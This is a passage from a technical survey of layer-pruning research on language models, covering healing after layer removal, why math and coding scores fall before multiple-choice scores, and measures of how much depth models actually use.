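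Gromov and colleagues argue that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the removed block and doesn't add knowledge. As evidence, they compare the angular-distance rule with a simpler rule that removes the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, the simpler rule did much worse on Llama 2 70B, and its accuracy quickly fell toward chance. After the same healing, the two rules gave nearly equal results. If the removed layers had held the knowledge needed for the questions, the model would have had to relearn it from a short run on web text, which seems unlikely.

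Healing could hardly have supplied the range of facts that MMLU covers, because it involved so little training. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, while healing used at most 328 million, less than 0.02% of that. The healing text was also general web text, not exam questions. For Llama 2 7B, the best MMLU scores came with rank-2 corrections, which add fewer than one trainable number for every thousand weights in a layer.

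The comparison between the two rules is less conclusive than it looks, because both tend to remove deep layers. The resulting models share many layers, so they should score similarly after healing whether healing repairs the connection across the gap or teaches the model something new. Comparing the removal of blocks from different parts of the network would be a stronger test. On Llama 2 7B, Gromov and colleagues found that removing random or early layers gave lower MMLU scores than their rule did, so healing doesn't make every choice of layers equally good.

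Healing also had effects beyond repairing the joint. In Mistral 7B, healing at a higher rank reduced the loss on web text but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Gromov and colleagues suspect that the larger corrections overfitted to the web text. Because they chose the rank for some models by MMLU score, their thresholds partly reflect a repair tuned to that benchmark.

Mending the joint can also mean replacing the computation that was there. Gromov and colleagues suggest a way to improve healing that they did not try, which is to add the following penalty during training:

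‖ x_intact(ℓ+n) − x_pruned(ℓ) ‖²

Here x_intact(ℓ+n) is the vector that leaves the block of n layers in the intact model, and x_pruned(ℓ) is the vector that reaches the gap in the pruned model. Making the penalty small would remove the mismatch by training the layers before the gap to produce what the missing layers produced. A model repaired this way might add no new facts and still compute the answer differently from the original.

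This matters more for simple behaviors than for broad knowledge. A few hundred million tokens of web text can't teach the knowledge that MMLU tests, but they contain many examples of copying a name or closing a bracket, and a short training run might teach these behaviors from scratch. An experimenter could test this by removing all examples of the behavior from the healing text. If the behavior still returned, the remaining weights probably already supported it. If it returned only when the text contained examples, healing may have taught it again, and the number of remaining layers would be weak evidence of how the original model produced it.

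## Which tasks fail first when layers are removed

When researchers remove layers from a language model, its scores on math and coding problems usually fall before its scores on multiple-choice questions about facts. Math and coding benchmarks also require longer answers and use stricter scoring, and either difference could make a task seem to need more layers than it does. The earlier drop therefore doesn't show by itself that reasoning needs more layers than knowledge does, which is a common explanation.

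### Deleting one layer at a time

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted single layers from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They tested each shortened model on GSM8K (math word problems), HumanEval+ (writing short Python functions that pass a set of tests) and XSUM (summarizing a news article in one sentence). Deleting certain layers sharply lowered the GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores but hardly changed the XSUM score. The XSUM score fell mainly when a deletion made all of the model's writing repetitive or incoherent. The layers that caused the sharp drops differed between models, and between math and code.

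Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training and Invariant after Post-Training*, deleted one layer at a time and tested the models on math, using GSM8K and MATH500 (500 competition problems), and on factual questions, using TriviaQA. Without the earliest layers, the models couldn't write coherent text. Among the other layers, the most damaging to delete were layer 23 in the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 7B and layers 15 and 18 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting one of these layers lowered math accuracy by 60 to 80%, while the worst deletions for TriviaQA lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30%.

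Nepal and colleagues found that the same layers were critical for math in four versions of each model: the pretrained one, one tuned on instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They conclude that pretraining determines which layers matter for math and that later training preserves the pattern. The agreement across such different training methods is good evidence for this, but they tested only two model families of similar size.

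The wrong answers suggest that the models could still interpret the problem but failed at the arithmetic. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how long she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen set out the right steps but calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20 / 8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

TriviaQA was scored more leniently than math. A TriviaQA response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, while a math response had to end in the right number. A model with layers removed could therefore ramble or list several candidate answers and still be marked correct on TriviaQA.

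### The same questions with different scoring

Scoring the same questions in several ways controls for the content of a task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, while generation requires the model to write its answer.

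Only deleting the earliest layers hurt performance much under likelihood scoring, but deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to generate its answers. The questions require the same facts either way, so the scoring method alone changed how much depth the task appeared to need. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text. Writing an answer also requires following a format and stopping at the right point, and a model can fail at these even if it has stored the fact.

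In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap when they removed the feed-forward parts of eight layers in Mistral 7B and kept the attention parts. NQ-Open, in the table, is a set of factual questions with short answers.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Intact model | Eight feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Likelihood | 62.1 | 59.1 |
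| WinoGrande | Likelihood | 78.8 | 71.1 |
| NQ-Open | Generation | 27.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Generation | 48.4 | 0.0 |

He and colleagues removed eight attention sublayers from a Qwen model and compared its output with the intact model's, token by token. The difference was smallest at the first token and grew from the second token on, when the pruned model was also continuing from its own altered text. On multiple-choice prompts, the letters A to D usually had low probabilities, which changed less than those of the leading tokens, so the same letter often still ranked first among the four. A pruned model can therefore score well on multiple-choice questions even if it would write completely different text from the intact model when generating freely.

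A model may still have an answer that it fails to write. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights in Qwen3 8B, rather than whole layers, and asked it questions about short passages. Of the questions that the intact model could answer both by picking an option and by writing the answer, the damaged model could pick the right option but not write it for about 28%. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. When given ten tries with some randomness, the damaged model answered 56.3% of questions correctly at least once, compared with 57.0% before the weights were removed.

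### Long answers can look deep

Small error rates per token compound over a long answer. If each token has an independent 0.99 probability of being correct after some layers are removed, the probability that a 200-token answer is entirely correct is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, even though none of its tokens needs more layers than a one-token answer does.

This can badly distort an estimate of needed depth. Suppose each layer removed from a 32-layer model adds 0.001 to the probability of getting any given token wrong, and the model passes if at least 80% of its answers are fully correct.

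| Tokens in the answer | Layers that can go | Apparent needed depth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 |
| 20 | 11 | 21 |
| 50 | 4 | 28 |
| 200 | 1 | 31 |

The estimate rises from 10 layers to 31 even though every token depends on the layers in exactly the same way.

Real answers are less simple, because a model can notice and correct a mistake, and one mistake can make others more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, made a more realistic comparison using 28 coding problems that a Qwen3.6 model had solved on every attempt. They split the problems by the length of the model's responses, then removed 30% of the width of its feed-forward parts, leaving the number of layers unchanged. The pruned model solved the problems with shorter responses 65.0% of the time and those with longer responses 29.9% of the time. As Song and Zheng point out, this doesn't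 prove that length was the cause, since problems that call for longer responses may also be harder at each step.

Repeated attempts can help separate random slips from a lost ability. A model that succeeds 13% of the time should succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 99% of the time. But when Song and Zheng removed half the layers from two models, the share of problems the models ever solved, in up to 512 attempts on code and 2,048 on math, fell to 9.4% and 5.4% of the intact models' share. Occasional slips in answers of a few hundred tokens can't explain so large a loss. They could explain failures on the longest answers, because a model with a 1% chance of a slip at each token has only about a 10⁻¹³ chance of writing 3,000 tokens without one, and no realistic number of attempts would help.

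Reasoning models produce the longest answers, since they may write thousands of tokens before giving a solution. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from two of them, Qwen3 8B and s1.1 7B. As they removed more layers from Qwen3 8B in order of Block Influence, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard contest problems, was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Averaged over three ways of choosing layers and with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, AIME accuracy was 45% with one layer removed and 15% with two removed. With two layers removed, raising the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens increased accuracy only from 8% to 15%.

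Wang and colleagues also deleted every layer individually and found that almost all of them mattered for AIME, whereas Nepal and colleagues had found only a few critical layers for easier math. Answer length could explain this difference, because a drop in accuracy per token that is too small to notice in a 200-token solution can ruin a 5,000-token one. Alternatively, harder problems may use more layers. Accuracy on AIME alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

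Some of the failures are endless repetition. With all its layers, Qwen3 8B repeated a long phrase at least ten times in 10% of its AIME responses. That share rose to 40% when the layer with the lowest Block Influence was removed, and to 100% when two layers were removed. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that pruned reasoning models largely kept the ability to reach correct answers but increasingly failed to finish. A benchmark that marks unfinished responses as wrong would count this failure to finish as lost reasoning.

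Repetition explains only part of the lost accuracy. In the models Wang and colleagues studied, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the repeated phrases but didn't restore accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama still wrote fluently after many of the deletions that caused sharp drops in math and code scores. They found the reverse in Mistral, where deleting layer 24 made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, without a corresponding drop in its scores.

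### Testing arithmetic with a single token

To avoid the problem of length, Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic with one-token answers. They gave the models 200 prompts of the form "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:" and compared the next-token probabilities of the ten digits. They recorded how often the right digit ranked first and how much its log-probability changed when a layer was missing.

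The model generates no text in this test, so it can't build on its own mistakes, break the required format or fail to stop. Deleting certain layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large drops on both measures, and the same region was important for GSM8K. So at least part of the damage to math comes from lower accuracy on individual tokens, not only from small errors accumulating. The written solutions also suggest this. In a problem about eggs, one shortened model correctly set up 32 × 6 but gave the result as 364 instead of 192.

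The test can't distinguish a layer that does the arithmetic from one whose removal disturbs the later layers that do it. The right digit may also have dropped only to second place, as with the demoted answers Wen and colleagues found, although the log-probability gives some indication of how far it dropped.

The test may also require more depth than the arithmetic in a written solution. To answer (7 + 5) − 6 with a single token, the model has to do both operations in one pass through its layers. When it writes out a solution to a GSM8K problem, it can write 12 first and subtract in a later pass. Deleting layers could therefore make the one-token answer wrong even if the model still gets each written step right.

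There was also no equally short factual test, such as giving the first token of a capital city's name, to show whether arithmetic is more fragile than recall when length and scoring are the same.

Removing a layer can also break a narrow coding ability, which an evaluator can detect by sorting failed programs by type of error. Without layer 23, Qwen 2.5 7B made many more mistakes in matching parentheses. In one faulty program, a model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one. Longer programs are more likely to fail this way, since a single wrong bracket anywhere stops the program from running. Layer 23 is also the critical layer for math in Qwen 2.5 7B, so it probably does something that both tasks rely on and isn't specialized for arithmetic.

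Nepal and colleagues removed the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer separately. In Llama's layer 18, removing only the feed-forward part hurt math performance nearly as much as removing the whole layer, while removing only the attention part had little effect. In Qwen's layer 23, both parts contributed to math performance. Two layers can therefore look equally critical in a deletion profile but work quite differently.

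### Recovery after fine-tuning

If training after the removal (healing) easily restored a lost ability, the remaining layers would be enough for it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of each model's layers, then trained the remaining layers on the intact model's responses. When those responses were to general instructions, Llama kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on benchmarks that required written answers.

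They then tried a more targeted repair, using the intact models to generate eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem and training all the weights of the shortened models on the nearly 60,000 results.

| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K before training | GSM8K after training | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
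| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | – | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that even favorable fine-tuning doesn't restore the original performance. But the targeted repair wasn't the best one for either Llama or Mistral, so these scores understate what the remaining layers can do. In another experiment, Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K with a quarter of its layers missing, after a lighter form of training on general instructions. Mistral reached 28.5% when they removed seven layers instead of eight and added reinforcement learning.

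Wang and colleagues' results varied even more with the repair. After they removed two deep layers from Qwen3 8B and fine-tuned it on 1,000 reasoning examples, the best of five learning rates gave 57% on AIME and the worst gave 20%. Some of this spread is chance, because the test has 30 problems and each is worth more than three percentage points. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples generally helped more, but the model still scored below the intact one, and the gap widened as the models got more tokens for reasoning.

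The one-token arithmetic test also showed lasting damage. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy to 29%; guessing would give 10%. Healing recovered some of the loss, and Llama ended at about 50%, compared with 60% for the intact model.

Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Depth received much more repair. It has half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Nvidia trained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original model. Shrestha and colleagues report that arithmetic accuracy fell from 58% in the original to 13% in Minitron and didn't recover after further fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, Minitron scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score.

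This is weak evidence about what sixteen layers can learn. Minitron lost twice the share of its layers that the other models did, and its developers used a different selection rule and different training data. They also reported stronger results after further training on math, code and instructions, which the public version had not received. Shrestha and colleagues treat the case as suggestive, not as proof that recovery is impossible.

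### Is knowledge shallow and reasoning deep?

Song and colleagues place knowledge and retrieval in shallow layers and reasoning in deeper ones, and Gromov and colleagues had drawn a similar contrast from their first pruning results. Several experiments fit this division. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the value for a given key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting any later layer had almost no effect. The pattern was similar on HellaSwag. On GSM8K, by contrast, Qwen3 8B's accuracy dropped sharply when layer 23 or layer 35, its last, was deleted.

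However, Song and colleagues used likelihood scoring for the key-value task and HellaSwag but generation for GSM8K, so their comparison changes both the task and the scoring method. When they used likelihood scoring for MathQA, a math benchmark, no single-layer deletion lowered accuracy by more than about 8 points. Factual recall also no longer appears to depend only on early layers when a model has to write out its answers. Middle and deep layers mattered for written MMLU answers, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, NQ-Open scores collapsed along with GSM8K scores.

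Reasoning can depend on shallow and middle layers too. Deleting layer 6 of Qwen3 8B also caused a sharp drop on GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 8B, the critical layers for math are in the middle of the network. Song and colleagues found that this model and a version of it trained on a stronger model's reasoning were most sensitive to losing shallow and middle layers.

The order in which tasks fail can reverse. Summarization was robust to most single deletions, but Shrestha and colleagues got a different result when they removed the deepest quarter of Mistral 7B's layers and healed the model. It kept 88% of its score on MBPP+, a coding benchmark, but only 10% on XSUM, a summarization benchmark. A ranking of layers can also depend on the text researchers use to score them. Wang and colleagues found that Block Influence ranked layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3 8B as the least important on text from books, but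 layers 2, 3 and 1 on math problems. The ranking for Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

Finally, recalling trivia may need many layers even though no single layer is critical for it. Suppose that, apart from the layers every behavior shares, arithmetic needs only layer 15, while recalling a fact needs any six of ten middle layers. Deleting layer 15 would break arithmetic, but deleting any one of the ten would not break recall, although recall needs more layers.

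## Effects of a skipped layer on later layers, and whether harder problems use more depth

A benchmark score can show that a model fails without a certain layer, but not how later layers used its output. To find out, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. They wanted to know whether models solve multi-step problems by building each step on the results of earlier ones. If so, models should use deep layers more on harder problems.

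### Measuring the effect of one layer on another

Let c(ℓ) = x(ℓ+1) − x(ℓ) be the vector that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream in a normal run, and c_s(ℓ) the vector it adds when the model skips an earlier layer s. The effect of layer s on layer ℓ is

effect(s, ℓ) = ‖c(ℓ) − c_s(ℓ)‖ / ‖c(ℓ)‖

If layer ℓ normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) without layer s, the difference has length 3 and the normal contribution has length 5, so the effect is 0.6. An effect of 0 means that layer ℓ adds the same vector with or without layer s. Repeating this for every pair of layers shows which layers depend on which.

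Csordás and colleagues made two versions of this map. In the first, they skipped layer s at every token position and measured the effect at all positions. In the second, they skipped it only up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on the tokens after that. The layer can influence those later tokens only if attention in a subsequent layer reads what it wrote at the earlier positions, so the second version captures results that later tokens reuse and excludes work used only for the prediction at the same position. They also measured how much each skip changed the model's output probabilities.

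The main maps use 10 prompts from GSM8K, and each entry is the largest effect across the prompts and sampled positions. Low values are therefore more informative than high ones, because a low value means that the skip had no strong effect in any tested case, whereas a single unusual token can produce a high value.

### What the second half of the network does

In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on how the model processed or predicted later tokens, but a large effect on the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and computes little that later tokens use. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions showed the same contrast. In the instruction-tuned 70B model, all layers mattered somewhat more for later tokens, but the difference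 between the two halves remained.

Qwen3 32B was a partial exception because many of its early layers, as well as its late ones, had weak effects on later tokens. The model seemed to start combining information across positions only around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of the earlier information.

Part of the decline with depth follows from the architecture. The last layer's output at a position is used only for the prediction at that position, so it can't affect later tokens in this test. The second-to-last layer can affect them only through the last layer. But layer 41 of an 80-layer model still has 39 layers after it, so this limit can't explain a sharp drop near the middle.

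The test also uses fixed text, which removes one way late layers influence later tokens. When a model writes its own answer, a late layer can change which token it writes, and every later position can read that token. A late layer that picks the right digit in a written calculation may therefore greatly affect the rest of the calculation but show almost no effect on later tokens in the map.

A strong effect on a later layer doesn't prove that the layer needed the skipped one. If the later layer compensates for the missing contribution, its own contribution changes, which raises the measured effect even though the compensation makes the skip less harmful.

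*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to seven families of protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words, and found that late layers usually had weak effects there too. This pattern was clearer in larger ESM2 models. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. Some of the models fill in masked positions and have no "later" tokens, so Siji and colleagues skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at other, masked ones. These models generally had a second region of weak effects near the start, which Siji and colleagues relate to the idea that networks process their input in stages.

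### The depth score and its flat result

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced each map to one number. They averaged the effects of each layer ℓ on all later layers to get its importance e_ℓ, and then calculated the depth score

d = Σ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

The score rises if importance shifts toward later layers. It measures where the important layers are, not how many there are, as three importance profiles for a four-layer model show.

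| Importance of layers 1 to 4 | Layers with any importance | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5, 0, 0, 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The first profile's score is (2 · 5 + 3 · 5) / 10 = 2.5, and the second's is (1 · 5 + 4 · 5) / 10 = 2.5. A harder problem could therefore use twice as many layers without changing the score, if the extra layers were spread evenly on both sides of the average.

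Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for difficulty-rated competition problems from the MATH dataset and for questions from MQuAKE, which require the model to chain a known number of facts, or hops. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops. The score did not increase with difficulty in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models they tested. They also plotted each layer's importance separately and found no sign that deep layers became more important for harder problems. This makes it less likely that the score stayed flat only because changes on both sides of the average canceled out.

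Another of their experiments, residual erasure, tests how deep into the network the model keeps using the information at a token. It replaces the vector at one position and layer with an average vector and measures how much the answer changes. In an arithmetic problem with several operations, a model that worked through them one by one should need the numbers for the last operation at deeper layers than those for the first. Llama 3.1 70B didn't use the numbers for later operations at deeper layers, and erasing vectors in the second half of the network had minimal effect. The Qwen3 models used information from the problem in deeper layers than Llama did, but the depth didn't increase for later operations either.

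The flat result on MATH may be weak evidence about serial computation within a single pass through the network. If the answer text includes the working, a harder problem can have more written steps, each needing no more layers than a step in an easy problem. With 20 examples per level, a small increase in depth could also be hard to detect. MQuAKE is a better test, because the model can't look up the second fact in a chain until it has found the first.

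### Do deeper models compute something new?

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether models with more layers use them for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more steps. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map A to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error

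‖x_14B(m) − A · x_1.5B(ℓ)‖ / ‖x_14B(m)‖

Each layer of the smaller model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the larger one, so layer 14 of the smaller model would correspond to about layer 24 of the larger. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model mostly does the same computation in smaller steps. If it used its additional layers for new computation, many of its layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller model. They tested only one pair of models because training the maps between layers took 80 GPU-days.

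The error is measured over the whole residual stream, so missing a small but important new result can change it very little. Suppose a map has a relative error of 0.30, and the larger model adds a new component that is a tenth of the stream's length and at right angles to the existing error. If the map misses this component completely, the error rises only to about 0.32.

If larger models do stretch the same computation, more layers take part in the same behavior in the 14B model than in the 1.5B model. But the larger model might still work with some of those layers removed.

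The smaller steps may still be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers scored better, even after controlling for width. Deeper models could gain some of this advantage by refining each prediction more precisely, without longer chains of reasoning.

### Training can change how depth is used

Csordás and colleagues trained a standard transformer and MoEUT, a looped model, from scratch on arithmetic from the DeepMind Math dataset, and these models did use more depth for later steps. In residual erasure tests on four examples, information for later calculations stayed relevant at deeper layers, especially in MoEUT.

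The models also used more of their layers when they were trained to predict only the answers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model trained on whole texts has to use some of its capacity to predict the questions, which are often unpredictable. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy was 63% when trained to predict only the answers and 36% when also trained to predict the questions. The standard transformer's accuracy was 48% and 41%, respectively.

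Fine-tuning a pretrained model had much less effect. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic, the change in individual examples was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer, although the effect maps seemed to show much deeper computation. The results suggest that standard transformers can learn to use more depth for later steps, but that ordinary pretraining doesn't strongly encourage it. However, these results are based on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

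The design of the residual stream also affects whether more layers help. *DepthBench* compares models with about 400 million parameters that are either shallow and wide or deep and narrow. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the validation loss of a standard Pre-LN model from 2.759 to 2.782. The same change lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections, which maintain several residual streams, and from 2.751 to 2.718 with full attention residuals, which let each layer directly use the outputs of all earlier layers. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, so the flat results from Llama and Qwen may not apply to them.

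### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang repeated many of these measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides their two logit-lens measures of effective depth, they used a third based on the cosine similarity between what a layer adds and the residual stream. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing existing features, a value near zero that it is adding new ones, and a positive value that it is strengthening existing ones. By this measure, effective depth is the point where the average similarity turns from negative to positive.

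The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the cosine measure, the share stays roughly constant as the models grow, so the number of layers after this point grows too. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers and leave much of their depth underused. The two logit-lens measures give weaker support for underuse because they place the change in the last fifth of the network or later. For the 7B model, effective depth is 21 of 28 layers by one definition and 27 by another.

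Training a model to write long chains of reasoning didn't increase its effective depth. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. By the cosine measure, the 32B reasoning model had an effective depth of 67% on GSM8K, compared with 73% for the base model, and both had 73% on AIME 2024. They therefore attribute the better reasoning to longer texts rather than to deeper computation for each token.

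To test the effect of difficulty, Hu and colleagues compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024. For the 32B instruction-tuned model, the cosine measure gave 69%, 73% and 69%, and the divergence measure gave 95%, 92% and 92%. They conclude that models don't use more layers for harder tasks.

This conclusion is stronger for large differences than for small ones. In all six 14B and 32B models, the effective depth given by the cosine measure was at least as great on the math benchmarks as on HellaSwag. But in all three 32B models, the divergence measure was highest on HellaSwag. The divergence measure also had little room to rise, since a 64-layer model at 95% has only three layers left. It was also erratic for the 1.5B reasoning model, giving 75% on HellaSwag, 7% on GSM8K and 89% on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly those based on the logit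 lens.

An effective depth that barely changes with the task is more likely to be a property of the model than of any particular behavior. Gahtan and colleagues found similar consistency within model families. Their measure of distinct residual states was 40 to 41% below its theoretical reference value in OLMo 2 models of three sizes, and 23 to 28% below it in the Pythia models.

### Family relations and answers of one token

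*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a task with more precisely controlled difficulty. Each prompt is a short story that links people through a chain of 2 to 10 family relations. For example, in a two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael, so the next token should be "daughter". Every answer is a single token, so the model has to work out the relation without writing any intermediate steps.

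Curth and colleagues used the logit lens at the final position, rather than layer skipping, to find the layer at which the right answer became readable. They tested 100 stories for each chain length on pretrained GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. But in some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories.

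Differences in final accuracy can make an easy task seem to need less depth than it does. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 0% between layers 20 and 28, reaching 80% for short chains and 20% for long ones. It passes 10% at layer 21 for the short chains and layer 24 for the long ones, although both began rising at the same layer. Curth and colleagues distinguish between when accuracy starts to rise and how high it gets, but the start of a slow rise is hard to detect with only 100 stories.

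Their other method, causal patching, traces when information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. Then they restored the vector from the original story at a single layer and position. If D is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's logit, then

recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

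with negative values counted as zero. For example, if D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

Restoring the vector at the changed word works only in layers before its information has been copied to other positions, while restoring the one at the final position requires that the information has already arrived there. In the layers where neither works well, the information is passing through other positions.

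In most pretrained models, information left the changed word at earlier layers in longer stories. Curth and colleagues interpret this as using more layers to combine information. However, the information also tended to reach the final position earlier, so the process may have started sooner without using more layers, for example by running from layer 8 to 18 instead of from layer 10 to 20. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier but no longer reached the final position earlier, which fits their interpretation better. They call the overall evidence for pretrained models limited.

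Fine-tuning on the task made the pattern clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by changing all the weights or by adding small LoRA corrections to the attention weights. With both methods, the models combined information over a wider range of layers when the chains were longer, starting earlier and finishing later. In the fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, the correct answers to stories with longer chains also became readable at later layers, while with LoRA this depth was about the same for all chain lengths.

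Full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general language ability. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15.6 to more than 1,000 after full fine-tuning, but only to 15.7 after LoRA. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has to preserve its language ability has fewer layers available for the new task, because the early ones still have to combine tokens into words. How much depth a behavior uses may therefore depend on what else the same weights have to do.

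### Why the results disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B had a flat depth score on MATH and MQuAKE, but in the same model, correct answers about family relations became readable at earlier layers when the chains of relations were short.

The depth score and the logit lens measure different parts of the computation. The depth score uses a layer's effects on later tokens, so it misses additional work in late layers that affects only the current prediction. In the family task, the whole answer is the current prediction. If a model used five more layers at the final position for a ten-hop story, the logit lens would show it, but the depth score would not, because there are no later tokens for those layers to affect.

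Curth and colleagues emphasize that the earlier studies defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. Averaging could easily hide a difference in depth. If 10 tokens in a 200-token answer use ten more layers than usual, the average rises by only half a layer. Averaging would also mix the very different depths that Gupta and colleagues found for the first and last tokens of short answers to MQuAKE questions.

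A longer chain may also need only slightly more depth, even if the model does all the necessary composition. A model could combine neighboring relations in pairs, such as turning "mother's brother" into "uncle", roughly halving the chain each round. Two relations would take one round and ten would take four, so the ten-hop story would need only three more rounds. Sibling relations often add even less, because Elizabeth's brother has the same father as Elizabeth.

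Curth and colleagues partly tested whether the measures were responsible by applying some of the older ones to the family stories. They measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream, and the cosine similarity between the two. In pretrained models, the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent, even in models where the logit lens had shown a difference. In fine-tuned models, the cosine similarity changed clearly with chain length. The older measures can therefore miss a modest change that the logit lens detects.

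The logit lens is also limited because it shows when an answer becomes readable through the output matrix, not when the model has computed it. For example, family relations became readable at quite different depths in Phi-4 and the Qwen 2.5 models, although their architectures are similar. To find out how many layers each question needs, an experimenter would have to search separately, for easy and hard questions, for a shorter layer program (a sequence of layers to run in place of the standard order).

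## Searching for the shortest set of layers that answers one input

Two research groups have searched for a separate layer program, or list of layers to run, for each question instead of one that works for a whole benchmark. In a six-layer model, for example, the program (1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6) skips layer 3 and runs layer 5 twice, so it has six steps but uses five different layers.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, call a program valid for a question if it produces the right answer. The length of the shortest valid program may not directly measure the depth the question needs, because the search tests programs against the right answer until its budget runs out, and some may succeed by luck.

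### Repeating layers

Layer programs add an intervention that deletion studies lack. If layer k receives x and runs twice in a row, the result is

x + f_k(x) + f_k(x + f_k(x))

Running a layer a second time adds a serial step without adding weights. The input to the second run already contains the layer's own contribution, so it differs from the inputs the layer received in training. Repeating m of a model's N layers once multiplies the computation per token by (N + m)/N.

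Repeating layers often hurts performance. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with each block of consecutive layers run three times, one block at a time. Accuracy on WinoGrande always fell below the unmodified model's 68.75%, in some cases nearly to chance. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) describes more elaborate ways to repeat a middle block, borrowed from numerical methods for solving differential equations.

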